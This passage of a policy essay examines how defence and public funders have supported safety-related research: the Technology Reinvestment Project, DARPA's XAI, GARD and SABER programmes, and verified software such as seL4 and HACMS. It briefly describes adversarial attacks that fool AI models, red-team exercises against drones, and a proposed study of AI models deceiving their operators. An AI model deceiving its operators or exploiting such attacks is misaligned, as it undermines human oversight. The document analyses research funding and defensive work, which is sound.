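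These assessments contradict each other less than their tone suggests, because they define success differently. If a defence contractor developed an uncooled infrared sensor and the Army adopted it, the Potomac Institute would count a success, while the commission would see a defence contractor still making military equipment. The commission found that most projects aimed at military production, and the Potomac Institute found that two thirds never reached a military user. Both findings can be true, because a project could aim at military production and still not reach a military user. White, Bell and colleagues (1996), in *A Survey of Dual-Use Issues*, observed that different groups defined "dual-use" in ways that supported their own positions.

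The assessors had interests that matched their conclusions. DARPA helped to pay for the 1999 review, whose preface thanks two former TRP managers for their support and insight. The Potomac Institute had already recommended that the whole Pentagon adopt dual-use methods. Bischak wanted the government to cut defence spending further and invest the savings in public needs such as education and transport. GAO had less at stake, but it examined the aims of 11 projects when few had finished.

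### Safety work among the projects

Several TRP projects were meant to make people safer. The examples below come from the descriptions by Cooper and the White House.

| Project | Safety benefit | Civilian customers | Benefit to the military |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescue tools | Free people trapped in cars or rubble | Fire departments | Keeps a maker of detonators in business |
| Train control | Locates every train precisely, even in tunnels | Urban railways | Cheaper equipment for locating army units |
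| Airport radar | Detects dangerous weather while tracking aircraft | Civil aviation | Better missile defence and airborne fire control |
| Surgical simulation | Trains doctors to treat injured limbs | Medical training | Practice on battlefield wounds |
| Optical inspection | Helps to find faults during manufacturing | Electronics manufacturers | Cheaper circuit boards and displays |

So a commercial test did not exclude safety work, but each team was developing equipment or software that an identifiable organisation could buy and use. Safety was often only part of the attraction. The developers of the train control system promised unprecedented safety, but they also expected it to cost half as much as conventional systems and to double the number of passengers a railway could carry in the rush hour. A railway might have bought it for the lower cost and extra capacity alone.

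Research on whether complex systems can be trusted is harder to find. None of GAO's 11 projects set out to prove that software was correct or to study why it failed. The closest was probably CommerceNet, an early online marketplace that tested security standards among other things. Information technology received 30% of the money for development projects in 1993, and the White House's examples include software standards, reusable software components and speech-activated computers. The stated aims of these examples were mainly to lower costs and make systems work together. The subject of trustworthy systems was known at the time, since researchers were working on secure operating systems.

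These examples cover only some of the projects. A project on aircraft controls or medical records could have included a good deal of reliability testing that its one-paragraph description leaves out. The 1999 review describes all 112 projects it covered, and someone could search those descriptions for assurance work.

### What carries over to AI safety

The TRP showed that thousands of organisations would compete for grants that covered at most half their costs, and that some of the resulting technologies could find both military and civilian users. It can't show how the commercial test affected which projects were selected, because there was no similar programme without the test. The rules also changed with each of its three competitions, so the TRP was not a single experiment. The Potomac Institute cautioned that its own figures on proposals and participants did not support any real measure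 of success or failure.

The closest parallel today is SBIR's strategic breakthrough award, which has a similar matching rule. The TRP's history suggests that the agency providing the money will gradually shape such a programme around its own needs. If the Air Force paid for half of a robustness tool, it might well ask the developers to protect military drones from attacks first, and the chatbots that most people use later. The developers might accept, since it would be easier to argue that industry would not fund drone protection alone.

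The comparison is weaker where the TRP relied on mass production. The Pentagon wanted civilians to buy infrared sensors because making 100,000 a year lowers the cost of each one. A finding about AI deception costs almost nothing to copy, so having other buyers doesn't lower the government's price. A market test could also encourage secrecy. Ownership was already difficult to negotiate in the TRP, where companies resisted any government claim to their private knowledge.

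Stowsky points to an older policy that might suit safety research better than the TRP. In the early years of integrated circuits, the Pentagon and NASA promised to buy them at premium prices, which gave companies a reason to develop them. The TRP offered nothing similar on the civilian side. For instance, it helped develop hybrid engines for city buses, but no civilian agency promised to buy the buses. A similar commitment to buy good tests for deception would create a customer for some safety research, though not for the open study.

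As the TRP was ending in 1995 and 1996, Congress made its commercial aims less important, and the money went to projects that the armed services wanted rather than to research without a customer. Removing a commercial test from a defence programme may therefore leave the deception study unfunded unless the military wants to know the answer.

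## DARPA programmes that reached users and those that did not

The TRP's commercial test was unusual for DARPA, which does not ordinarily ask research teams for a sales forecast or matching money. DARPA's other programmes therefore give some idea of what happens to research that starts without such a test. Richardson quotes the defence secretary Neil McElroy, who in 1957, the year before DARPA's creation, wanted an agency to make sure that "no important thing remains undone because it does not fit somebody's mission". The deception study could easily be an important piece of work that goes undone for that reason.

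### How DARPA starts and ends programmes

DARPA pays outside companies, universities and laboratories to do its research. A programme manager, who usually stays for three to five years, gathers ideas from researchers and the military and combines several projects into a programme. The manager must then persuade an office director and the agency's director to approve it (Cheney and Van Atta, *DARPA's Process for Creating New Programs*, 2019).

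To propose a programme, DARPA managers answer a list of questions that George Heilmeier, the director from 1975 to 1977, drew up. They must explain what they want to do, how people do it today, what is new about their approach, who would care if it succeeded, and what it would cost, but they don't have to say who would buy the result. They must also propose midterm and final "exams" that would show whether the programme is working.

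A manager who wanted to fund the deception study could answer "Who cares?" by pointing to every military office that relies on AI. The exams might be harder to write, because nobody knows in advance what a study of how deception arises will find. A final exam could be to predict, from the training records of twenty models, which ones deceive their users.

The rules provide for cost-sharing in one case. According to a solicitation from DARPA's information office, a team seeking a certain kind of prototype agreement must either include a participant with less than $50 million in recent defence contracts or pay a third of the cost. A team that includes a start-up would therefore not have to pay that share.

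DARPA's budget has hardly changed for decades. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency* puts it at $3.59 billion in 1996 and $3.50 billion in 2021, both in 2021 dollars. The agency therefore has to end old programmes to make room for new ones, and a typical research programme lasts only three to five years.

A DARPA director can still insist that a project have a user. In 1975 DARPA wanted to build a prototype aircraft that radar could barely detect, but Heilmeier, its director, would not proceed without the Air Force's backing. The Air Force saw limited value in the plane and had other priorities, notably the fighter that became the F-16. The Pentagon's research chief, Malcolm Currie, won its support by agreeing not to take the money from existing Air Force programmes. The prototype led to the F-117A stealth aircraft, which the Air Force went on to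 use a great deal. The project would probably have died if DARPA had required the Air Force to pay for it from its existing budget.

Lockheed asked to join the early concept work without pay and later developed one of the two most credible designs. A company may work unpaid when it hopes to sell a fleet of aircraft, but a team studying deception in AI models would have no comparable contract in prospect.

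### A transition rate that GAO could not calculate

GAO's *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency* (2015) examined how well DARPA's results reached military users. DARPA successfully completed 150 programmes between fiscal 2010 and 2014, and some of their technologies clearly moved into use. But DARPA defined and assessed these outcomes so inconsistently that GAO could not report a reliable rate of transition to users. Even a reliable rate would have left out programmes that DARPA abandoned.

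DARPA and GAO disagreed, for example, about a project on biofouling, the growth of marine life on submerged surfaces. DARPA had recorded it as "follow-on development", according to Nextgov's *Watchdog* (2015), while GAO counted it as a failure to transition because its funding had stopped. Such differences could change the overall rate considerably. Suppose 60 of the 150 programmes reached users and another 30 led to further development that later lost its funding. The rate would be 40% by GAO's standard and 60% by the looser one.

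GAO then examined ten randomly selected programmes in detail. The most important factors in successful transitions were military or commercial demand for the technology and a link to a field of sustained interest to DARPA. Both were generally visible at the start, while two other factors emerged only once the work was under way.

Ten programmes are too few to show how much demand matters. The link between demand and transition is also partly true by definition, because a technology can't move to a user unless somebody wants it. These programmes therefore don't show that DARPA should fund only research with visible demand. DARPA's sustained interest is a more encouraging factor for safety research, because the agency can provide it itself by funding the same field repeatedly.

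GAO also found that DARPA treated transition as a secondary priority. Programme managers were responsible for it but received little training, and their superiors' regular reviews did not always cover it. The agency had stayed out of most Pentagon programmes meant to help bring new technology into use, saying that it could not easily meet their requirements within three to five years.

GAO recommended regular reviews of transition plans, more training, and wider release of technical data from completed programmes. The Department of Defense declined all three. It replied that DARPA's director already discussed transition throughout a programme's life and that training tailored to each manager worked better. By June 2018 nothing had changed, and GAO closed the recommendations as not implemented. Of the three, wider release of data would probably have helped non-commercial safety research most,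 because outsiders can use published data without buying anything.

A separate GAO review found that half of 44 completed projects in the Pentagon's Rapid Innovation Program had reached users. Mature technology and a military user's commitment at the start both helped. We can't tell from this what DARPA loses by not requiring a committed user, because it deliberately starts with much less mature technology.

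### Who paid after DARPA

Richardson counts a DARPA product as having transitioned if the military adopted it in a system already in use or in a major development programme. About 60% of the products that transitioned in the 1990s went straight from DARPA to a military acquisition office, which paid for the rest of the work. Another 30% went through companies that spent significant sums of their own before selling to the military, and 10% went through military laboratories.

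Every route therefore required funding from someone other than DARPA. This definition, like the measure in the Air Force study, does not count a published warning that stops the military from buying a deceptive model.

In the Potomac Institute's ratings, the products that companies developed further had the highest average impact. Companies may have picked the most promising products, so the ratings may not be an argument for requiring private money. The products companies developed were also more mature when they left DARPA.

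Nearly 90% of the successful products from the 1990s had at least reached a prototype tested in realistic conditions. Richardson reports that many military customers complained that DARPA stopped work on a technology before they could use it. The agency also had few ways to promote a product after its programme ended, particularly if the manager had left. A safety tool might therefore fail to find a user because its manager's term ended a year before a suitable military programme began.

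Richardson also concluded that solutions to national problems were generally harder to transition than products for a single customer. The deception study would have this difficulty even inside DARPA, because no single office would be obviously responsible for continuing it.

### Siri, self-driving cars and missing failures

TechTalks' *Inside DARPA's effort to create explainable artificial intelligence* (2019) credits DARPA with groundwork for Siri. CALO, a DARPA project to build a software assistant, began in 2003 and was led by the research institute SRI International, which later spun off a company called Siri. Venture capitalists funded the work of turning the technology into a product, and Apple bought the company in 2010.

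The other example is the Grand Challenge of 2004, a race for driverless vehicles. In 2009 Google started its own self-driving project, hired leading members of the competing university teams, and paid for years of further development. DARPA did not need to identify the private investors in advance, but in both cases one eventually saw a product it could sell.

These examples don't show how often DARPA's research finds a market. CALO would look just as impressive whether it was one of two software projects the agency funded or one of two hundred. Cheney and Van Atta add that DARPA publicises its successes more than its failures, that managers speak more freely about publicised programmes, and that journalists then write about those programmes.

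The Potomac Institute identified 124 products that had reached the military over forty years, but it did not try to document every failure. The failures may have been just as mature as the successes, so we can't tell whether maturity made the products succeed. The list also omitted successes. When the institute studied the programmes begun in 1991 more thoroughly, it found that its earlier list for the 1990s contained only half of their successful products.

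### DARPA's work close to AI safety

DARPA has funded several programmes on whether people can rely on AI systems. These five are close to AI safety research, although most also serve a clear military purpose.

| Programme | Dates | Aim |
|---|---|---|
| Explainable AI (XAI) | 2017–2021 | Help users understand AI systems and know when to trust them |
| Assured Autonomy | Announced 2017 | Keep checking the safety of machines that learn |
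| Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD) | 2019 to about 2024 | Protect AI models from inputs meant to fool them |
| Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning (ANSR) | Announced 2022 | Make AI and machine learning more trustworthy |
| Securing AI for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) | Announced 2025 | Find out how well military AI withstands attack |

DARPA planned its Explainable AI (XAI) programme in 2015 and funded four years of research from 2017 (Gunning, Vorm and colleagues, 2021, *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program*). The programme had three tasks: building models that people can explain more easily, designing ways to present the explanations, and studying what makes an explanation effective (Gunning and Aha, *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*). For instance, if an AI system labels a truck as hostile, the operator should be able to see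 which features led to the label and reject the label if those features are irrelevant.

*Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021), written by participants in the programme, describes how hard it was to explain AI to non-experts and to find reasonable quantitative measures for user studies. Asking users whether they were satisfied would not be enough, because a persuasive explanation could make people trust a system that is wrong.

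XAI's clearest influence was on other researchers. According to *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021), the term "explainable AI" dates from 2004 but became popular in the field after DARPA published a paper on the programme. Records of sales and defence contracts would not show this influence. It is hard to know how much explainability research would have happened without DARPA, since interest in AI was growing quickly anyway.

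Engineers usually test a machine before its release and assume that it will keep behaving the same way, but a machine that learns may change. DARPA's Assured Autonomy programme addressed this problem, with driverless vehicles and drones in mind (DARPA, 2017). *Assured Autonomy* (2022), a notice from DOT&E, the Pentagon office that oversees operational testing, describes the programme's goal as "continual assurance". Engineers treat the safety case from the design stage as provisional and keep checking it while the machine is in use.

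Its first phase lasted 18 months and paired companies with universities, including Boeing with the University of California, Berkeley, according to ExecutiveBiz's *Industry-University Research Teams Explore Autonomous Tech Safety Methods Under DARPA Program*. These pairings gave the methods a possible route into products, because an aircraft maker has its own reasons to want proof that an autonomous system is safe. DOT&E also posted notices about GARD (2022) and XAI (2022) in May 2022. Its interest is a good sign, since it oversees weapons tests and could use all three kinds of research, but the notices don't show that it adopted any results.

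### GARD's tools and their recipients

GARD has the best-documented path to a user. The "deception" in its name means people deceiving AI models, the reverse of what the deception study examines. At the programme's launch, DARPA (2019) called such attacks an acute safety challenge and gave the example of an altered stop sign that a self-driving car's software read as a 45 mph speed limit.

Existing defences usually worked only against particular attacks. Researchers in DARPA's GARD programme were to develop theory explaining why models are vulnerable, then build defences against broad classes of attack. According to the solicitation, *Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD)*, the agency planned several awards for this work and one for a separate technical area, and grants were one possible form of funding. Intel (2020) announced that it would lead a four-year, multimillion-dollar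 project with the Georgia Institute of Technology.

In December 2021 DARPA released a testbed, datasets and tools from its GARD programme to the public (DARPA, 2021; DARPA, *GARD*). The Armory platform lets researchers repeat the same attacks on different defences. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox helps developers test and protect their own models, and the APRICOT dataset supports research on printed patches that confuse object-detection software. Google's researchers contributed "test dummies", simple defences on which others can practise their attacks.

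DARPA also gave some of GARD's tools to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office, according to DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024). Matt Turek, deputy director of DARPA's information office, said the recipients could adapt them for military use. He warned that a sticker could make software mistake a tank for a school bus.

The programme gained this user despite a change of leadership. Hava Siegelmann was the programme manager named in the solicitation, but by May 2022 DOT&E listed Bruce Draper as the project lead. Turek, who had led XAI, was by then a senior official who could speak for GARD, so some people at DARPA stay with a subject for longer than one programme.

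The Pentagon requested $10 million for GARD in fiscal 2024 and nothing for 2025, because the work was ending. That one-year request equals the two-year budget assumed in O'Brien and colleagues' survey, but it is small for DARPA, which expected to spend about $506 million on applied research in information and communications technology in fiscal 2024, according to its *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2019).

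GARD might have passed a commercial test anyway. IBM, Intel and Google took part, and companies that sell AI have reason to want models that a sticker can't fool. GARD is more like the robustness tool in the earlier example than the deception study. A commercial funder might have paid for the defences but been less willing to fund the general theory or let competitors use the testbed for free.

### The position in 2026

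DARPA's newer programmes continue this work. In *DARPA Seeking Proposals for ANSR Program to Improve Trustworthy AI*, McCormick (2022) reported the launch of ANSR, a programme on systems that combine neural networks with explicit symbols and rules. DARPA's formal call, *Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning (ANSR)* (2022), came from the same information office that ran GARD. The government also requested $310 million for fiscal 2025 for AI Forward, a DARPA initiative on trustworthy AI, so the agency remained interested in the subject after GARD ended.

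SABER is closer to battlefield use than GARD was. Most demonstrations of attacks on AI had taken place in laboratories, according to DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025). SABER is meant to set up a red team, which attacks systems to expose their weaknesses. The team will test autonomous aircraft and ground vehicles that the military could field within one to three years, according to ExecutiveGov's *DARPA Announces Securing AI for Battlefield Effective Robustness Program*. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reported a $3.9 million award to the defence company BAE Systems.

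A programme with an obvious user may make better use of GARD's ideas than another theoretical programme would. But if later programmes all moved towards obvious users, DARPA would leave less room for safety research that has no user yet.

The Pentagon's leaders are also emphasising quick results. At the Senate Armed Services Committee hearing *To Receive Testimony on the Science and Technology Priorities* (2026), the department's technology chief, Emil Michael, described his task as delivering battle-ready technology. He had cut a list of 14 priority areas to six, including "applied artificial intelligence". An Army official said at the hearing that the Army was requesting less money for basic research and more for applied research.

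DARPA and the AI office that received GARD's tools now both report to Michael. This could make handing over research easier, since one official can press them to cooperate, but it could also weaken DARPA's freedom to fund work that no other part of the department wants.

The AI office has since become the Super Intelligence Office after President Trump ordered agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". The Pentagon says its existing programmes will continue. But the office's website now names only its two most senior officials (Vincent, 2026, *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*), so outsiders will find it harder to learn who looks after the tools and whether anyone uses them.

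### Does the need for a buyer return?

Dropping the commercial test for a safety tool mostly postpones its need for a buyer. A testbed like Armory needs engineers to fix faults and add new attacks, and somebody has to pay them after DARPA stops. GARD's users can still download what its researchers released, but a defence built against sticker attacks in 2021 may be little help against attacks in 2026. Companies might maintain the parts that protect their own products. The rest would need a government office to act as the buyer and fund their upkeep.

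A published finding can last without a paying customer, because developers can act on it for free. DARPA could protect the deception study by funding it long enough to produce such a finding, whereas a matching grant would exclude it at the start.

The protection is weaker for research that takes ten years. Researchers in alignment theory might need two or three DARPA programmes in a row, and they would have to persuade each new manager that the subject was still worth funding. Having a user for the research would help, even if the rules didn't require one.

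DARPA also chooses research for its defence value. That has worked well for robustness research, because an enemy can exploit a weak model, and fairly well for explainability research, because soldiers have to decide whether to rely on a machine. None of the five programmes explicitly aimed to find out how AI models come to deceive their operators. A DARPA manager could propose such a programme without naming a customer, but would still have to convince the director that it mattered more to national defence than competing programmes.

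DARPA could reduce the problem for tools by paying for a few years of maintenance. Richardson recommended in 2001 that the agency sometimes keep supporting a promising product after its programme ends, until the timing is better. For $500,000 a year, a twentieth of GARD's last budget request, DARPA could probably employ two or three engineers to keep the public tools working. Otherwise it has to persuade others to take over, which can be slow. DARPA was still pushing the military to adopt its resilient software tools in February 2025 (Albon, *DARPA touts 'formal methods' for nipping cyber disasters in the bud*, 2025), more than a decade after it began HACMS, its programme on verified software.

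## Case study: verified software after its public funder withdrew

HACMS used formal verification, in which researchers write a mathematical proof that software meets its specification and a computer checks the proof. Companies have tried to sell verified software since the 1980s. Governments have rated it and funded the research behind it, and in one well-documented case a government withdrew its funding. This history is probably as close a parallel to AI safety research as any older technology offers.

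Proofs about software take scarce experts years to write, and their main benefit is preventing harm. Suppose two drones fly equally well, but one costs more because its manufacturer has proved that a hacker can't take over the controls. A buyer can't see the difference by flying them, and if nobody ever attacks either drone, the extra money will look wasted. An AI developer that pays for research on deception has the same difficulty showing what it got for its money.

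The parallel has limits. A programmer can specify exactly which parts of memory a program may change, but nobody can define deception by an AI model so precisely. Verified software is also a product, which makes it more like the robustness tool than the deception study. It should therefore pass a commercial test more easily than much AI safety research.

### Secure operating systems that few customers bought

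In the 1970s the US military wanted people with different security clearances to share a computer without secrets leaking between them. *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust* (MacKenzie and Pottinger, 1997) recounts that a panel advising the Air Force estimated in 1972 that the Air Force was losing $100 million a year because no existing computer could do this safely. The research therefore had a government user that could put a dollar figure on the problem, and the deception study has no such user.

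In 1983 the Pentagon published the Orange Book, a set of criteria for rating the security of operating systems. Officials expected companies to start with a low rating and work upwards as customers demanded more. The table shows how many evaluations ended in each rating, counting new versions of the same product separately. The figures come from Lipner's *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (2015).

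| Rating | What the system needed | Evaluations, 1984–1998 |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Computer-assisted proof that the design fits a formal model of security | 4 |
| B3 | A convincing argument that the design fits the model | 5 |
| B2 | A documented formal model | 6 |
| B1 | Secrecy labels on data, with rules that users can't switch off | 28 |
| C1 and C2 | Controls that users set on their own files | 33 |

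Even A1 required proof only about the design. Two specialists in automated proof, Boyer and Moore, objected that a program deserves no trust until someone has shown that its running code follows the design. Another researcher, Peter Neumann, replied that by the time anyone had proved everything, the manufacturer would be three or four releases ahead. He thought the quickest benefit came from finding flaws in the design.

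Honeywell's SCOMP, the first system to receive an A1 rating, sold fewer than 30 copies and never broke even. When the company planned a new version, its marketing staff estimated that an A1 rating would enlarge the market by at most about 5% over a B3 rating, so Honeywell did no further formal work. The computer maker DEC spent most of the 1980s developing a secure kernel (the core of an operating system), tested it successfully with outside users, and cancelled the project in 1990 because it expected too few sales.

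MacKenzie and Pottinger describe a vicious circle. Proof and evaluation took so long that a secure system was expensive and out of date when it reached the market. Buyers chose newer, cheaper products, and the low sales raised the cost of each secure system further. Export controls also shrank the market. Government agencies asked for strong security when they invited bids, then waived or weakened the requirement. Officials' statements of need were a poor guide to what agencies bought in this case, though some commercial tests accept such statements as evidence of a buyer.

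The cost of the formal work is unusually well known for LOCK, a secure system that the US government commissioned in 1987, because the contract required detailed records of working time. Smith (2001), who worked for the company that built LOCK, calculates in *Cost Profile of a Highly Assured, Secure Operating System* that the formal work added about 58% to the cost of the security-critical software. It uncovered 68% of the flaws that the developers found in the most important security mechanisms. But when the company turned LOCK into a guard for military email, formal methods could detect only 14% of the flaws it found, so the product still needed a great deal of ordinary testing.

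Military and government sites used the mail guard, and its design became the basis of a commercial firewall. Some of the research therefore reached customers, but in narrower products than LOCK, which had begun as a general-purpose secure system.

Demand had already collapsed when the Pentagon changed its purchasing policy in 1994 to favour commercial products over ones built to military specifications. DEC cancelled its kernel in 1990. By that year, according to Lipner, only two general-purpose operating systems had earned a rating of B2 or higher. Lipner was the DEC manager who cancelled the kernel, so he is not an independent source, and some of his colleagues believed that it had enough potential users. But in 1991 the National Academies also described demand for trustworthy systems as limited and concentrated in defence and industries such as banking.

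MacKenzie and Pottinger link the search for cheaper commercial products to the budget cuts after the Cold War, but they stress that the market for highly secure systems was already undermining itself. The 1994 policy therefore probably made a revival less likely without causing the decline. The Pentagon later had doubts about some of what it bought. In *Security Product Trust Demands Laboratory Test and Evaluation*, Robinson (2000) reported that it was preparing to require laboratory tests before purchase, after commercial security products had been "hurriedly placed in use".

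The government did create demand for the lower ratings. A 1987 policy with the slogan "C2 by '92" required agencies that handled national security information to use systems rated C2. Most manufacturers had their standard products rated, and the number of evaluations increased markedly. A purchasing rule can evidently create a market for safety when the safer product is close to what companies already sell.

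### Proving a kernel correct

The Orange Book left out proofs about code because such proofs seemed impractical for programs as large as a secure kernel. In 2009, an Australian team called Trustworthy Systems completed such a proof for the seL4 kernel. The team worked at NICTA, a research centre that later became part of Data61, the digital arm of Australia's national research agency, CSIRO.

A kernel controls which programs can use which parts of the computer, so a fault in it can expose everything else. seL4 is a microkernel, which does only what must run with full privileges, and it has about 10,000 lines of code.

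The team first wrote an abstract model of what the kernel should do, then proved that the code can behave only in ways the model allows. They also proved that the model keeps programs apart unless someone has authorised them to communicate. Suppose a drone runs its camera software and its flight controls on the same computer. If the model forbids the camera software from changing the flight controls' memory, then no programming error in the kernel can allow that change. Later the team extended the proof to the binary code that the processor runs, so users no longer had to trust the compiler that translates the source code.

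Designing and writing seL4 took two person-years, and proving it correct took 11 more, according to *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017). The proof took five and a half times as much labour as the software, not counting another nine person-years the team spent improving its proof tools. That is far more than LOCK's 58%, but LOCK's developers had proved properties of the design, not the code.

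### Inviting attackers to test the vehicles

DARPA's decision to start HACMS depended heavily on two earlier achievements, seL4 and a verified compiler called CompCert from the French research laboratory INRIA. DARPA's managers wanted to know whether the same methods could protect whole vehicles. The aircraft part of the programme received $18 million over four and a half years, according to Trustworthy Systems' *SMACCM*, and involved Boeing, Rockwell Collins, the software company Galois and the University of Minnesota as well as the Australian team.

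The programme began by giving a red team of professional hackers six weeks with the unprotected vehicles and all their source code. They found serious weaknesses in every vehicle. In one demonstration, they took control of a small quadcopter in flight and crashed its operator's computer.

Researchers then replaced most of the quadcopter's software. They proved that the new software would ignore any message that was malformed or came from an unauthorised sender, and that any valid message that reached the aircraft would eventually take effect. They also proved it memory-safe, meaning it never reads or writes memory it shouldn't. This rules out a common attack in which a hacker sends a message too long for the space reserved for it and the excess overwrites part of the program. The red team had another six weeks with full access to the new code and failed to break in.

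In a harder second test, engineers installed seL4 on the quadcopter and on Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly with or without a pilot. They left some ordinary, unverified software in a separate compartment, since few manufacturers can replace all their software. The red team started with full control of that compartment. It could destroy the camera software there, but it couldn't reach the flight controls. According to DARPA's *Revolutionizing Cyber Resiliency for Military Systems*, the red team later repeated the attack with two test pilots on board the helicopter and again couldn't reach the flight controls. The pilots noticed no difference in how the aircraft flew.

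These tests let potential buyers see a benefit they would otherwise have had to infer from several hundred thousand lines of proof. A developer of AI safety methods could similarly invite outsiders to try to make a protected model misbehave. A failed attack is weaker evidence than a proof, though, because a more skilled attacker might succeed.

The proofs also left out a lot. HACMS assumed that the hardware worked correctly and that attackers couldn't touch the vehicle. Someone could still jam the radio so that no message arrived, and a proof didn't guarantee that the engineers had specified the right behaviour. Such assumptions can fail. Researchers who tested compilers with random programs found a few bugs in CompCert, in an unverified part and in its description of the hardware.

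Fisher and colleagues, who managed HACMS, hoped to reverse the vicious circle of the 1980s. If the military required proofs in its contracts, companies would learn to produce them and could then use the same skills for pacemakers and insulin pumps.

### CSIRO disbands the team

In May 2021 CSIRO told the Trustworthy Systems team that it no longer fitted the agency's strategy. InnovationAus reported that staff would move to AI projects or lose their jobs. A CSIRO spokesperson described the team's field as mature and "well supported outside the organisation".

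CSIRO's chief executive, Larry Marshall, gave more reasons at a Senate hearing on 3 June. He said seL4 was very mature and free for anyone to use, so he found it hard to see how Australia could build an industry on it. He also said AI was now the priority, and that CSIRO had concluded that creating a company around the technology was "not really feasible in Australia" (Sadler, *CSIRO boss explains why seL4 team was dumped*).

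Marshall also regretted that so little of the benefit from an earlier deal had come back to Australia. The chip company Qualcomm had paid once, with no continuing royalties, for a predecessor of seL4 that went into about two billion mobile devices.

Arrow argued that a company undervalues research whose benefits it can't keep, and Marshall applied much the same reasoning to a country. seL4 could protect a Boeing helicopter or a Chinese electric car without earning Australia anything. A national agency that judges research by what its country earns from it will undervalue open safety research, even if the agency doesn't seek a profit itself.

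Gernot Heiser, the team's founder and a professor at the University of New South Wales (UNSW), responded in the blog post *Trustworthy Systems Research is Done*. He agreed that companies could already use seL4, but compared CSIRO's view to calling combustion engines a solved problem once one had powered a car. The team hadn't yet verified the kernel for multicore processors and wanted to extend proofs from the kernel to complete systems at a cost comparable to that of ordinary software.

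It was also working on timing channels. A program with access to a secret can keep the processor busy until a chosen moment, and another program can work out the secret from when it next gets to run. US researchers had struggled with such leaks in the 1970s, and in 2021 no operating system was guaranteed to prevent them.

### Four explanations for the decision

The kernel's maturity only partly explains the decision. It was ready for use, and a research agency can reasonably leave the upkeep of a finished product to others. But timing channels were still an open research problem, and both the Australian Research Council and the US Air Force were paying for work on them.

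A general lack of money is also a poor explanation. The restructuring threatened up to 70 jobs, but CSIRO was creating about 100 others and expected staff numbers to recover within two years, according to iTnews' *Data61 dismantles research group behind seL4 secure OS*. Heiser says CSIRO even returned the Air Force's money for the timing research, which it would have had good reason to keep if its only problem had been a shortage of funds.

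The shift to AI is the best-supported explanation. CSIRO's managers gave it as a reason at the time, and the government had just announced A$124 million in new AI funding. Heiser accepted that his team didn't do AI. But the budget announcement can't be the whole explanation. Heiser told iTnews that the team had already lost more than half its members in the previous 12 months.

Marshall told the Senate that the work was stopped because forming a company was difficult, which is the clearest sign that commercial prospects mattered. CSIRO's first public statement hadn't mentioned that difficulty, so he may have been defending a decision made on other grounds. Heiser objected in *There's more to it, Dr Marshall!* (2021) that the team had already produced several start-ups, the latest only weeks before. He added that Data61 would have to close most of its research if every project had to be able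 to become a company.

The shift to AI probably meant cutting some groups, and poor commercial prospects made the verified software group easier to cut. CSIRO doesn't seem to have applied a fixed commercial test to all its projects. A funder can therefore disfavour work that has no market even when its rules don't mention markets.

Some of the money may also have gone to work closer to AI safety. CSIRO planned more work on "trustworthy AI", and its written answer to the Senate listed projects to find weaknesses in AI systems. Heiser argued that such work still needs secure software, because a hacker who controls the computer can override whatever a well-behaved AI system decides. On this view, a self-driving car needs both kinds of protection, and CSIRO was replacing one with the other.

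### Where the work went

Within two weeks UNSW's computer science school agreed to support the remaining team of about a dozen people until the end of 2021. The Chinese carmaker Li Auto and A*STAR, Singapore's public research agency, had reportedly shown interest in taking over the team. Heiser called the money "a very important buffer" in iTnews' *UNSW gives dumped Data61 seL4 research group funding lifeline* and expected it to give the team time to find support for the following year.

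The team had prepared for something like this by helping to set up the seL4 Foundation in 2020, a non-profit through which companies could pay for the kernel's development. By July 2021 its members included the electric-car makers Li Auto and NIO, and Horizon Robotics, which makes computers for self-driving cars. The Australian Army was using communication devices built on seL4.

American public money also supported the kernel. The team was taking part in CASE, DARPA's successor to HACMS. DARPA later started PROVERS, which develops tools to help engineers without specialist training to design software that is easier to verify, and to repair proofs when the software changes.

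SBIR paid for a different kind of support, a US centre for seL4 users. While Data61 still ran most of the seL4 training, the American company IAI set up the centre with a Phase I award, then won about $1.47 million in Phase II to expand it. The case for a US centre was that Australia was far away and US export rules made some joint development difficult. The centre offered training, maintenance and some new development, and IAI planned to turn it into a self-supporting non-profit. A programme with a commercial test can therefore help a free technology by paying for services its users need, though those users would have less reason to pay for a general theory of timing channels.

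By 2025, seL4's users included Boeing, Collins Aerospace and the engineering company DornerWorks, according to the National Academies' *Defense Software for a Contested Future* (2025). The proofs had grown from about 480,000 lines in the 2017 account by Fisher and colleagues to well over a million. Some of that growth came before CSIRO withdrew, but the research survived the withdrawal.

The verified software team shrank and changed funders. It lost people with rare skills, and those who remained had to spend time looking for money. The kernel had the best chance of surviving because carmakers and defence companies wanted it. Work on timing channels was at greater risk, since the Australian agency had sent back money that the US Air Force had been willing to spend on it. The growth of the proofs doesn't show how much of the work on timing channels was lost or delayed.

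The team also had unusual advantages: a famous result, working software, foreign partners and a founder who already held a university post. The restructuring affected researchers in several other fields at Data61, who may have had none of these. A small group working on deception in AI models could disappear after a similar decision without anyone outside its field noticing. The case shows that safety research can survive the loss of its main public funder, but not how often it does.

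### Who pays for proofs now

Much of the work of verification is the same however many people use the result, so the number of users matters greatly. LOCK's formal work took 37,581 hours. That would be about 1,250 hours per customer for 30 customers (slightly more than SCOMP had), but a little over two minutes each for a million. This helps explain why the National Academies found that most successful verification projects concerned small components that were both critical and very widely used.

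For decades, advocates of software verification argued that proofs were worth their cost because nothing else gave as much assurance. The argument convinced few companies, since nobody could quantify the benefit. Verification teams at Amazon and Microsoft had more success by promising faster development and faster software. In 2024, Amazon's cloud business introduced a verified program that decides who may use its customers' data and services. It handles more than a billion requests a second and answers them three times as fast as the program it replaced. Because the engineers could prove that a change was safe, they could make improvements they would otherwise have considered too risky.

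AI safety research may find private funding in the same way, but only when it also makes models faster or easier to improve. Fisher and colleagues suggest that liability for software errors could also create demand for proofs in some industries.

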